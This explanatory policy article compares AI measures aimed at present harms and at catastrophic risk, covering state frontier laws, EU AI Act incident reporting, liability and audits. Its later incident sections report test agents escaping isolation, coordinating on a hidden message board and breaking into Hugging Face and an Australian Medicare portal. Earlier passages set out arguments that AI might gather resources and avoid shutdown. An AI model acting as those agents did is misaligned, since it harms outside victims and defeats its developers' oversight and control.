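# AI policy measures that serve both present harms and catastrophic risk, and measures that set them at odds

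## The two sets of concerns and the policy tools at issue

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) face two sets of concerns. Present harms are injuries, discrimination, fraud, privacy loss and similar damage that AI systems already cause. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes or enables loss of life or damage on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Some people want policy to address present harms first, some want it to prevent catastrophes, and others want both but disagree about how.

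*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) gives two examples of present harm: an abusive partner who threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs, and hiring algorithms that discriminate against women and racial minorities. The catastrophic risks include that a model might give expert-level help to someone building a biological weapon, or escape its developer's control and attack computer networks on its own.

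Some American states define catastrophic risk with numerical thresholds. Under California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, it is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois use the same wording. These thresholds are far below extinction, but they exclude harm that accumulates over many separate incidents, such as a biased hiring tool rejecting a million applicants one at a time. Some fraud would qualify, because the listed crimes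 include theft by false pretense and a single unsupervised scheme that cost over $1 billion would meet the threshold. The legal line between the two concerns therefore depends on the size and concentration of the harm as well as its kind.

Older writing calls the two concerns "near-term" and "long-term". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, object that discrimination and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, and that "near-term" can imply that people who care about them are short-sighted. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, objects to "long-term" because forecasts of transformative AI have shortened. The most ambitious forecast in 2020 had a median three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had fallen to less than ten years. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's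 agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the evaluation group METR reported that August. AI systems acting outside their authorised limits can therefore no longer sensibly be called a "long-term" concern.

### AI ethics and AI safety

Two loose communities have formed around these concerns. People in AI ethics prioritize present harms such as bias, privacy loss and deepfakes, while people in AI safety prioritize catastrophic risk, above all from AI that humans can no longer control. Many people belong to both communities or neither. Bristow and colleagues point out that these are also poor names, because protecting future generations is itself an ethical position and biased policing software is a safety matter for the people it misidentifies.

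The AI ethics community came out of research on algorithmic fairness, critical theory and the social study of science. The AI safety community draws on mid-twentieth-century worries about controlling machines, and many of its members come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited means. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near-synonyms, told an audience in November 2022 that the two groups "despise each other". Newspapers began covering the quarrel the next spring, after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models.

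Critics on the ethics side complain that safety researchers assign probabilities to disasters without evidence and draw loose analogies with nuclear weapons. They describe the safety community as a narrow group from elite institutions whose members can worry about extinction because algorithmic discrimination will seldom affect them. Some trace the community's ideas to eugenics. The complaint most relevant to policy is that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people AI is harming now. There is little evidence on this claim, which a later section discusses.

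Safety researchers answer that the ethics side dismisses catastrophic risk without arguing against it, and too often with insults. They say that if uncontrollable AI is coming, fixing biased algorithms alone would do little to prevent catastrophe. They also argue that the safety movement's origins have no bearing on the case for preventing a disaster.

Häggström expected the hostility between AI ethics and AI safety to be symmetrical, but concluded that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. His reading needs some discounting because he places himself mostly on the safety side. Bristow and colleagues also record safety advocates who dismissed discrimination as a "pet issue" or gloated over their own press coverage. Dismissing the other side's subject is different from asking that side to stop talking, but it explains some of the anger.

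The insults reflect a real disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. Häggström argues that machines far better than humans at the skills needed to take power are possible, since evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search and engineers can do at least as well. He thinks such machines may arrive fairly soon. Unless their designers give them goals that match human values, he argues, they may pursue other goals at humanity's expense, because high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and gathering resources and avoiding shutdown help with nearly all of them. He concedes that the claim about goals is not proven. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic from the ethics side, calls the scenario a "ghost story". The 2026 break-ins make it harder to dismiss concerns about AI systems exceeding their instructions, but they do not show whether anyone will build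 a machine able to overpower humanity.

The policy debate depends only partly on whether Häggström's argument is right. A person can use a model to make a weapon without the model going rogue, so someone who rejects every step of the argument may still want rules against that use. Conversely, two people who agree on all the probabilities may rank the problems differently because, as Bristow and colleagues describe it, safety work tends to count the greatest number of people, including those not yet born, while ethics work gives extra weight to those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

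Opinions on whether openly released models are dangerous, whether AI companies hold too much power, and whether recent progress amounts to much correlate with the divide between the two camps but do not follow it neatly. Bristow and colleagues list groups that fit neither stereotype, including open-source developers, security professionals, libertarians, people in poorer countries, and accelerationists ("e/acc"), who want faster development. They also find considerable agreement between the camps. Both doubt that companies take responsibility seriously, fear that design flaws built in today will be hard to remove later, and support many of the same policies. Bristow and colleagues drew on published statements rather than a survey, and knew of no comprehensive map of opinion, so their findings do not show how many people hold views between the two camps.

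New York's laws are rough evidence that lawmakers can address both present harms and catastrophic risk. The state requires operators of AI companions to remind users that they are talking to a machine and to try to detect suicidal thoughts. In October 2026 the governor signed another law, in effect from June 2027, that limits manipulative or flattering chatbot behaviour toward minors. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the state has both of these laws as well as one on catastrophic risk.

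### Whom the word "safety" serves

Some critics distrust the term "AI safety" itself. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, responds to a speech in which Kamala Harris, then US vice president, extended the term to cover threats to individuals as well as to humanity. Chen considers this clever politics but also a trap. He argues that once every harm is treated as a safety problem, the remedies are reduced to "standards here, reporting requirements there", and nobody challenges the surveillance and the loss of worker power that make AI profitable. He compares this to the Truman administration's "right to safety", which, according to the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, began as protection for Black Americans against mob violence and ended up modernising the police.

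Wang similarly argues that "safety" is what sociologists call a boundary object, a term that different groups share but understand differently. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the word to cover civil rights, job losses and biological weapons. Because the term is so loose, national security measures such as export controls on computer chips can also pass as AI safety. Wang regards these controls as mostly about competition with China, and rising tension with China may increase the danger to humanity as much as reduce it.

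Companies also have a commercial interest in talk of extinction, because it makes their products sound powerful. Bristow and colleagues write that this can bring them publicity, recruits, investment, and regulation that large firms can afford to comply with but their rivals cannot. Such talk can also draw attention away from copyright and surveillance.

Chen's forecast has held up fairly well. The three state laws on frontier AI, introduced at the end of this section, mostly require companies to publish and report information. Illinois also requires audits, but none of the laws regulates how companies gather data. It is less clear that the word "safety" caused this narrow focus, since California's legislature passed a stricter safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, which the governor vetoed (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The commercial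 argument is also limited, because a company can profit from talk of a real danger.

The usual reply is that industry gains most when the two groups fight each other. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) notes that a manifesto popular among Silicon Valley investors lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "social responsibility" together as "The Enemy". Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy*, written from within the safety community, adds that companies can use the language of present harms just as easily as the language of catastrophic risk. Nick Clegg of Meta urged policymakers to focus on "current problems" rather than "speculative future risks", while Meta had about thirty lobbyists working on AI. Industry and trade associations accounted for two-thirds of the meetings that members of the European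 Parliament held about AI in 2023.

These figures are evidence that industry lobbied hard, but not that the feud determined any outcome, and three states have since passed frontier laws with the feud unresolved. Events in Colorado support the narrower point that companies also resist rules on present harms. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by automated decision systems. Before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based on notices to the public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, says the rewrite dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

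### The instruments

Arnold and Toner name several measures that each community could support for its own reasons: more AI expertise in government, better ways of measuring what models can do, third-party audits, incident tracking, disclosure, and clear liability. Other proposals divide people much more. The instruments that the following sections examine are these:

- Incident reporting obliges developers to tell a public authority when an AI system has caused serious harm or, in some schemes, has come close to it.
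- Legal liability makes a company pay for damage that its system causes.
- Disclosure rules require developers to reveal what data they trained a model on, or what their tests found about its dangerous capabilities.
- Secrecy rules limit who can see model parameters, test results or hazardous research, so that attackers cannot use them.
- Independent audits bring in an outside party to check a developer's systems and its claims about them.
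- Whistleblower protection stops companies from silencing or punishing employees who report dangers.
- Risk-management frameworks set out the risks a company must look for and the steps it takes to reduce them.
- Licensing requires a developer to get government approval before it releases a model.
- Restrictions on open-weight models limit the release of trained parameters that anyone could then download, run and modify.
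- Moratoria and bans halt a kind of development or use, for a time or for good.

### Four laws that recur

Four laws come up under several of these headings. The European Union's AI Act applies across the economy. The other three are US state laws that apply only to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | Whom it covers | Threshold | Start date | Enforcer |
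|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU, and suppliers of general-purpose models | Mostly the use of the system; for general-purpose models, a presumption of "systemic risk" above 10^25 training operations | In stages from February 2025 to August 2028 | National authorities; the European Commission for general-purpose models |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | More than 10^26 training operations; "large" means annual revenue above $500 million | January 1, 2026 | State Attorney General |
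| New York RAISE Act | The same, for models with a link to New York | The same | January 1, 2027 | State Attorney General and an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The same | January 1, 2027; some duties January 1, 2028 | State Attorney General and the emergency-management agency |

The EU AI Act is the only one of the four that deals with both concerns at length. It bans a few uses, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. The bans have applied since February 2, 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment taking effect that month postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August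 2, 2028. The rules on general-purpose models therefore apply well before the rules on hiring software.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the first of the American laws, on September 29, 2025. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The revenue test is based on the previous calendar year and includes a company's affiliates. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, but only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty.

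New York's RAISE Act now follows California's definitions. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, identifies the amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 as the final version, so descriptions of the 2025 text are out of date. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. A new office called DIGIT, inside the Department of Financial Services, administers the act. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the Attorney General brings the lawsuits and announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026.

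Illinois came third, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the safety-framework and audit duties begin a year later. Under the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the state's emergency-management agency receives the reports, and only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties for breaches of the safety duties.

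All three state texts apply those penalties only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that crosses the computing threshold has duties but does not face those penalties for ignoring them. An employer or bank that only buys an AI tool normally falls outside all three laws. Each text adds its duties to those under other laws, so rules on present harms, such as discrimination and consumer-protection statutes, still apply to the companies it covers.

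Congress could change this through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Broadband Breakfast reported that Congress had passed no preemption statute as of November 29, 2026, and that the attempts so far had come from the executive branch. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred new state duties on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors now wants "floor" preemption, under which stricter state laws would survive. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a December 1 panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, proposed leaving deepfakes, fraud and children's safety to the states and catastrophic risks that cross state lines to Washington. His own Utah bill departs from that division, since it would have the state require AI companies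 to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

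## How to tell whether a measure serves both concerns

Supporters of a policy often claim that it will reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk. Checking this claim means asking how much the measure changes expected present harm (ΔP) and expected catastrophic harm (ΔC), and how much staff, money and legislative time it uses. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm times its probability, summed over all possibilities. ΔP and ΔC are each the expected harm with the measure minus the expected harm without it, so a negative value means the measure reduces harm.

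The answers sort measures into four classes:

| Class | Condition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | ΔP < 0 and ΔC < 0 | A security rule that protects both customer records and model parameters from thieves |
| Independent | One harm falls and the other stays about the same | A ban on sexual deepfakes |
| Conflict of effect | One harm falls and the other rises | Publication of a test report that exposes a product flaw but also explains how to make a toxin |
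| Conflict over resources | One measure lowers present harm, another lowers catastrophic harm, and neither raises the other harm, but together they need more than is available | Two inspection programmes that need the same few engineers |

A conflict over resources arises between two measures that draw on the same budget, whereas the other classes describe a single measure. A measure that serves both concerns can therefore still lose out to another that needs the same staff.

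To agree that a measure serves both concerns, people need to agree only on whether it raises or lowers each harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule cuts fraud losses by $50 million a year. It also lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%, which reduces expected losses by $100 million a year. A sceptic who thinks the disaster is a hundred times less likely would value that reduction at only $1 million a year, but would still agree that the rule serves both concerns. Now suppose the rule instead raises fraud losses by $50 million a year. Someone who accepts the higher probability sees a net gain of $50 million and supports the rule, while the sceptic sees a net loss of $49 million and opposes it. Disagreement about the probability of catastrophe therefore matters much more when a measure reduces one harm but increases the other. Real cases are harder to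 judge because people don't agree on the monetary value of deaths, lost privacy and discrimination.

### How the wording of a rule changes its class

Measures of the same type can belong to different classes if they differ in scope. An audit law that covers only hiring software may reduce discrimination but will hardly affect the risk of a catastrophe, so it is independent. One that covers only weapons and loss of control is also independent, because its benefit is limited to catastrophic risk. An audit law can be shared if it covers both hiring software and these catastrophic risks.

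Thresholds also matter, because a law that applies only above 10^26 training operations, as the three American frontier laws do, will miss a small model that rejects job applicants or clones voices for fraud. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) write in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that regulators struggle to define which models a rule covers, because developers keep modifying them. A regulator has to decide which updates require a new audit. If every security patch needs one, known flaws will stay in place longer, which could increase both kinds of harm.

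Confidentiality can also cancel a benefit. Guha and colleagues describe companies that made auditors sign non-disclosure agreements, reviewed their findings before publication or invoked trade secrets. If the results of a bias audit stay secret, rejected applicants cannot use them, and ΔP may fall to zero. But publishing everything is dangerous if an auditor has recorded how a model helped with a pathogen. A law could keep both benefits by requiring companies to publish the bias results and send the hazardous details only to a regulator.

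### A staffing example

As an invented example, suppose a regulator has 20 staff and receives two streams of incident reports, one about injuries, fraud and discrimination and the other about dangerous misuse and loss of control. A separate desk for each stream would need 12 people: 5 to log reports, check them and chase companies for missing facts, and 7 specialists to investigate. Two desks would need 24 people, so fully staffing one would leave only 8 for the other. The two reporting duties don't undermine each other's aims, but they compete for staff.

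The regulator could instead give both streams a single intake team. If 6 people can do the logging and checking that would have taken 10, the total is 6 + 7 + 7 = 20, and both streams fit.

All of the saving comes from work that the two streams share, since the regulator still needs 14 specialists. But general intake staff might mistake an early sign that someone is using a model to plan an attack for an ordinary chatbot complaint, and send it to the wrong team. A surge in fraud complaints could also occupy the whole intake team, because there are no spare staff. In the United States, the specialists would probably also work in different agencies. Guha and colleagues name eight that already regulate some AI products, and advise against creating a new "superagency" to replace them.

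Hiring four more people would also end the conflict, but no amount of hiring can fix a conflict of effect. Such people may be hard to find, since Guha and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022.

### Rules that miss the harm and goals that clash

A well-staffed measure can still fail to do what its supporters intend. Guha and colleagues, lawyers and computer scientists based mainly at Stanford, describe two ways this happens. One, which they call "vertical" misalignment, is a poor fit between a rule and the harm it is meant to address. In their account, this can happen because the rule's objective doesn't reflect the value people care about, or because firms comply in ways that don't advance the objective.

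Their example for present harm is the "80% rule" in US employment guidance, which treats a hiring process as suspect if it selects a protected group at less than 80% of the majority's rate. Many companies use that figure to test whether an algorithm is biased, and they commonly meet it by discarding data that correlate strongly with characteristics such as race. If the discarded data were the best predictor of job performance, the software passes the test but judges applicants less accurately.

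Their example of a catastrophic risk is bioweapons. They argue that restricting large open models may achieve little if attackers can use smaller or proprietary models instead, or find similar pointers on Wikipedia. They suggest that investigating laboratories outside the gene-synthesis industry's consortium might do more. The case for checking laboratories does not depend on how capable the models are. The comparison with Wikipedia is weaker evidence now, because it used a version of ChatGPT from 2024 or earlier and developers have since released far more capable models.

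In vertical misalignment, ΔP or ΔC is close to zero where supporters expected a fall, so a measure they advertised as shared is actually independent or useless.

"Horizontal" misalignment is a clash between goals. Testing a system for racial bias requires data about people's race, but the US Privacy Act pushes federal agencies to collect as little personal data as possible. Guha and colleagues report that 21 of 25 agencies required to assess their effects on racial equity named data problems as an obstacle. Privacy loss and discrimination are both present harms, so it helps to work out ΔP separately for each harm. Otherwise a fall in total present harm can hide a loss of privacy. The two main concerns conflict over open models. Fear of human extinction may lead lawmakers to restrict these models, although outsiders can find and correct bias more easily when a model is open.

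Guha and colleagues warn against proposals that claim to address "all that ails AI" at once. Their warning is a good reason to be suspicious of claims that a measure serves both concerns, but it does not rule such measures out. A measure can reduce both present and catastrophic harm even if no system can be fully private, fair, explainable and accurate at once. Guha and colleagues favour adverse-event reporting and better oversight of private auditors, either of which could plausibly reduce both kinds of harm. They are warier of licensing, partly because it may protect large incumbents.

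### Backing one policy for different reasons

People who rank the two concerns differently can still support the same measure. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose that they do so through an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law. The parties agree on what to do without settling why it is right. Stix and Maas recommend this when nobody is likely to resolve the underlying dispute soon and the practical problem is urgent.

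They suggest four areas where it might work: norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse, global rules on military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and limits on opaque systems that shape what people believe and do. One supporter of limits on opaque systems may want to stop companies from profiting from surveillance today, while another may fear that a future government could use the same tools to make its values permanent. Both can support a rule requiring operators to disclose what these systems are doing.

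The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the main precedent that Stix and Maas offer for this kind of agreement. They also describe three episodes in which they think unity or division among experts affected policy:

- Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s, most famously in a 2003 debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley. Stix and Maas think the field thereby missed a chance to get politicians interested in responsible development.
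- Biologists worried about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on shared safety standards.
- American scientists who opposed anti-ballistic-missile systems kept to a common set of policy goals and built links with officials and Soviet colleagues. They helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited those systems.

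Three chosen cases cannot show that unity caused the good results. The missile case also fits the proposal poorly. According to Stix and Maas, those scientists developed a new understanding of nuclear deterrence and spread it to policymakers, so they seem to have agreed on the reasons as well as the policy.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement of this kind has drawbacks. It may be brittle, because the parties have not worked out where it stops. For example, two groups might both support a reporting office with 20 staff, then fall out when a budget cut leaves it with 14 and they have to decide whose specialists go. The agreement is also a stopgap, and settling early on one policy may cut short a discussion that would have led all the parties to prefer another. They may also agree on something too vague to use, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". That statement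 commits nobody to anything, while a certification scheme with named safety tests would set specific requirements. Stix and Maas also admit that their proposal assumes the problems are urgent and the theoretical disputes hard to settle, which some people would deny.

### Three proposals from the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* is an early attempt to list measures that serve both concerns. It is one page long and was written while the EU AI Act was still a draft. The center, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, picked three existing proposals, two of them from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. The center gave a reason why each proposal would help with both concerns but offered no evidence about their effects.

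**Legal liability.** The center wants developers to remain responsible for harm instead of using a standard disclaimer to pass all responsibility to their customers. It expects this to provide redress for bias and misinformation and to make developers take safety seriously from the start. Liability works when a victim can trace the damage to a company that can pay. Bias is often hard to trace. Guha and colleagues note that an American plaintiff may have to prove that a less discriminatory alternative existed, which is difficult when the company can claim trade secrecy. A catastrophe can cause more damage than the company can pay for, so a firm worth $10 billion has no more to lose from a $1 trillion disaster than from a $10 billion one. Liability probably reduces both harms, but by less than the center implies.

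**Scrutiny of training data.** The present-harm argument is reasonable because outsiders who can see the data may find sources of bias, and authors may find that a company used their work without payment. The argument about catastrophe is the weakest of the three. The Center for AI Safety says that rules on data may help prevent "goal misspecification", in which developers train a system towards something other than what they wanted. But this can also come from the way developers reward a system during training, which inspecting the data would not reveal. The center adds that such rules would slow dangerous research. If so, the benefit comes from the burden of complying, and a rule that was cheap and easy to follow would lose it. A rule aimed at hazardous material, such as data on pathogens, would have a clearer link to catastrophic risk. Without such a focus, the measure looks independent.

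The center cites the EU proposal for human oversight, under which a person should be able to override a harmful decision by a high-risk system. Such oversight can catch an absurd loan refusal, and it can stop a dangerous system if someone notices in time. Its value depends on what the overseer can see. A manager who reviews job applications one by one may miss a bias that shows up only across thousands of them. A person supervising hundreds of fast-moving agents may have the authority to switch them off but learn of the problem too late. The EU duty also applies to particular uses, such as hiring, so it does not automatically cover a general-purpose model that its developer is still testing. Human oversight can serve both concerns, but the law has to give overseers time, information and power over both kinds of system.

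### Studies of the two research literatures

Shared measures might be easier to find if ethics and safety researchers already worked on the same problems. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for such overlap in 3,555 papers available by July 9, 2025. Their 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences, which both began in 2018. Safety research has no peer-reviewed conference entirely its own, so they took 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from work by 35 laboratories and individual researchers. One author read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk and of remedy.

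AI ethics and AI safety papers both study unreliable benchmarks, undisclosed training data, malicious use, weak governance and systems whose workings nobody can explain. Both also study how to learn what people value and build it into a system. Racial disparity and the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision appear almost only in the ethics papers, while hidden "backdoors" in models and AI systems that improve themselves appear almost only in the safety papers.

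The two concerns may require different measures even when they involve the same subject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers mostly treat governance as a way to assign liability and hold companies to account, whereas safety papers treat it as a way to keep systems robust and reliable. A law could achieve one of these aims without advancing the other.

They also had a language model read the full texts and score each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They classed the 95.4% of papers that scored low on both as "disengaged", including some that mention the other field in passing. The share that never mention the other field is 75% for ethics papers and 60% for safety papers.

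Only 163 papers did more. Of these, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side without much engagement, 59 made a serious attempt to connect them, and 32 rejected the other field's outlook. Of those 32, 26 were ethics papers, which fits Häggström's impression that the hostility comes mostly from the ethics side, though the numbers are small.

The scoring was fairly rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, and their initial agreement with the model was modest. It was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not a fully independent check. Even so, only a great many errors would overturn the finding that most papers stay within their own field.

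Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, reached a similar conclusion from co-authorship. In 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, 83.1% of collaborations linked authors from the same camp. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, but this was only slightly higher than the 52.9% that Roytburg and Miller found when they shuffled the labels at random. They also classed 51% of authors with two or more papers as "mixed" because their work matched keywords from both fields. Many researchers evidently touch on both subjects even if they seldom write with people from the other camp.

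None of this research measures policy. Ideas from researchers who never cite one another may still end up in the same statute, as happened with the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk uses and on systemic risk. Roytburg and Miller say that policy documents repeat the academic split, but they give only two examples and no count. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out funding, lobbying and goals that exclude each other, so their study could not show how often two laws conflict. A survey of papers also cannot show whether a law reduced either kind of harm once it was in force.

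Individual papers can still reveal conflicts between technical safeguards. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Weidinger and colleagues, who noted that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof by Ghazi and colleagues that making a system both private and resistant to attack is harder than making it either one alone. A lawmaker who required all of these protections could create a horizontal misalignment without knowing it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to study such interactions systematically, but none of the 59 papers that seriously connect the two fields addresses resistance to attack.

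## Incident reporting

Incident reports from companies can serve both AI ethics and AI safety, since a regulator that learns of one failure may be able to prevent the next. But most reporting rules cover only one of the two concerns, because each rule defines "incident" differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025. It adopts a broad one that includes both events that caused harm and near misses that could have.

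### How a reporting duty works

The duty for high-risk systems in the EU AI Act's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) shows the usual steps. It begins with a "serious incident", which the EU AI Act defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
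- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider, the company that supplies the system, must file the report as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several member states. An employer or other user that spots a serious incident must tell the provider and then the authorities.

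The report goes to the market-surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. That authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include withdrawing the product, and it passes reports about fundamental rights to the bodies that protect those rights. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), this year's amendments send the reports to the Commission's AI Office instead when a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model. Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the reports.

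The EU AI Act's duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems probably has no practical effect yet. *Article 73*, which contains the duty, took effect on August 2, 2026, but the amendments postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections contain the rules that make a system "high-risk". Orrick notes that hiring software already on the market when those rules start to apply, in December 2027, will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies it.

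Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, sets fixed deadlines for these reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead use the term "critical safety incident". There are also voluntary databases with no legal force. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and the OECD runs a monitor that collects news stories automatically.

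| Regime | What triggers a report | Who files, and how soon | Who receives it, and their powers | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Any of the four outcomes listed above | Provider: 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringement | National authority or AI Office; can order fixes, withdrawal or recall | No duty to publish |
| EU code of practice | The same outcomes, and serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | Signatories with "systemic risk" models: 2 days for infrastructure; 5 for a cyber breach; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest | AI Office; the Commission can demand information, restrict a model and impose fines | No duty to publish |
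| California SB 53 | Loss of control, or unauthorised access to model parameters, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Frontier developers: 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. The public may also file | Office of Emergency Services; the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
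| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | Frontier developers: 72 hours | Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Annual report |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment involving an AI system | Anyone; no deadline | A nonprofit's editors; no powers | Individual entries that name companies |
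| OECD monitor | News of an event in which AI led to harm or plausibly could have | Nobody; software gathers the stories | OECD; no powers | Individual entries |

### A biased hiring tool and the Hugging Face break-in

If an employer's software rejects qualified applicants because of their race, the incident meets the Article 73 definition, since racial discrimination in hiring breaches EU law that protects fundamental rights. The American laws do not cover the incident because it falls outside their definition of catastrophic risk.

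The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13, 2026. METR found that about 1,200 of the OpenAI agents under test, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Hugging Face, which used open-weight models in its own investigation, disclosed the break-in on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

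| Regime | Biased hiring tool | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, once the postponed rules apply | No; the agents were not a high-risk system |
| EU code of practice | Only if the tool runs on a signatory's "systemic risk" model | Probably |
| California SB 53 | No | Doubtful |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Not yet in force; doubtful under the same definition |
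| AI Incident Database | If someone submits it | Yes |
| OECD monitor | If the press reports it | Yes |

California's law may not have required a report of this incident, though it seems designed for such events. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the loss-of-control trigger does not apply. The damage also appears to be far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining trigger covers models that deceive their developer. The secret message board might count, but OpenAI could reply that the agents evaded its controls without deceiving anyone, or that the break-in did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

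The EU code fits better because it lists cyberattacks and does not require an injury. If it applied, OpenAI had five days from July 20 to report. The code may not cover a model still being tested, since the duty behind it concerns models that a company has placed on the EU market.

Under the test in the previous section, the two American laws are independent measures that deal only with catastrophic risk. The EU's rules come closest to a shared instrument, but they rely on two separate duties, one of which is postponed.

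### The Medicare breach and late discovery

OpenAI's agents also breached an online portal that the government agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health-insurance scheme. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach.

None of the regimes in the table would have guaranteed Australia an earlier warning. Their reports go to authorities in Brussels, the EU's member states, Sacramento or New York, and none of those authorities has a clear duty to tell a foreign government. If the EU code applied, OpenAI could have met its five-day deadline without telling Services Australia. Victims need a separate rule that requires the developer to notify them directly.

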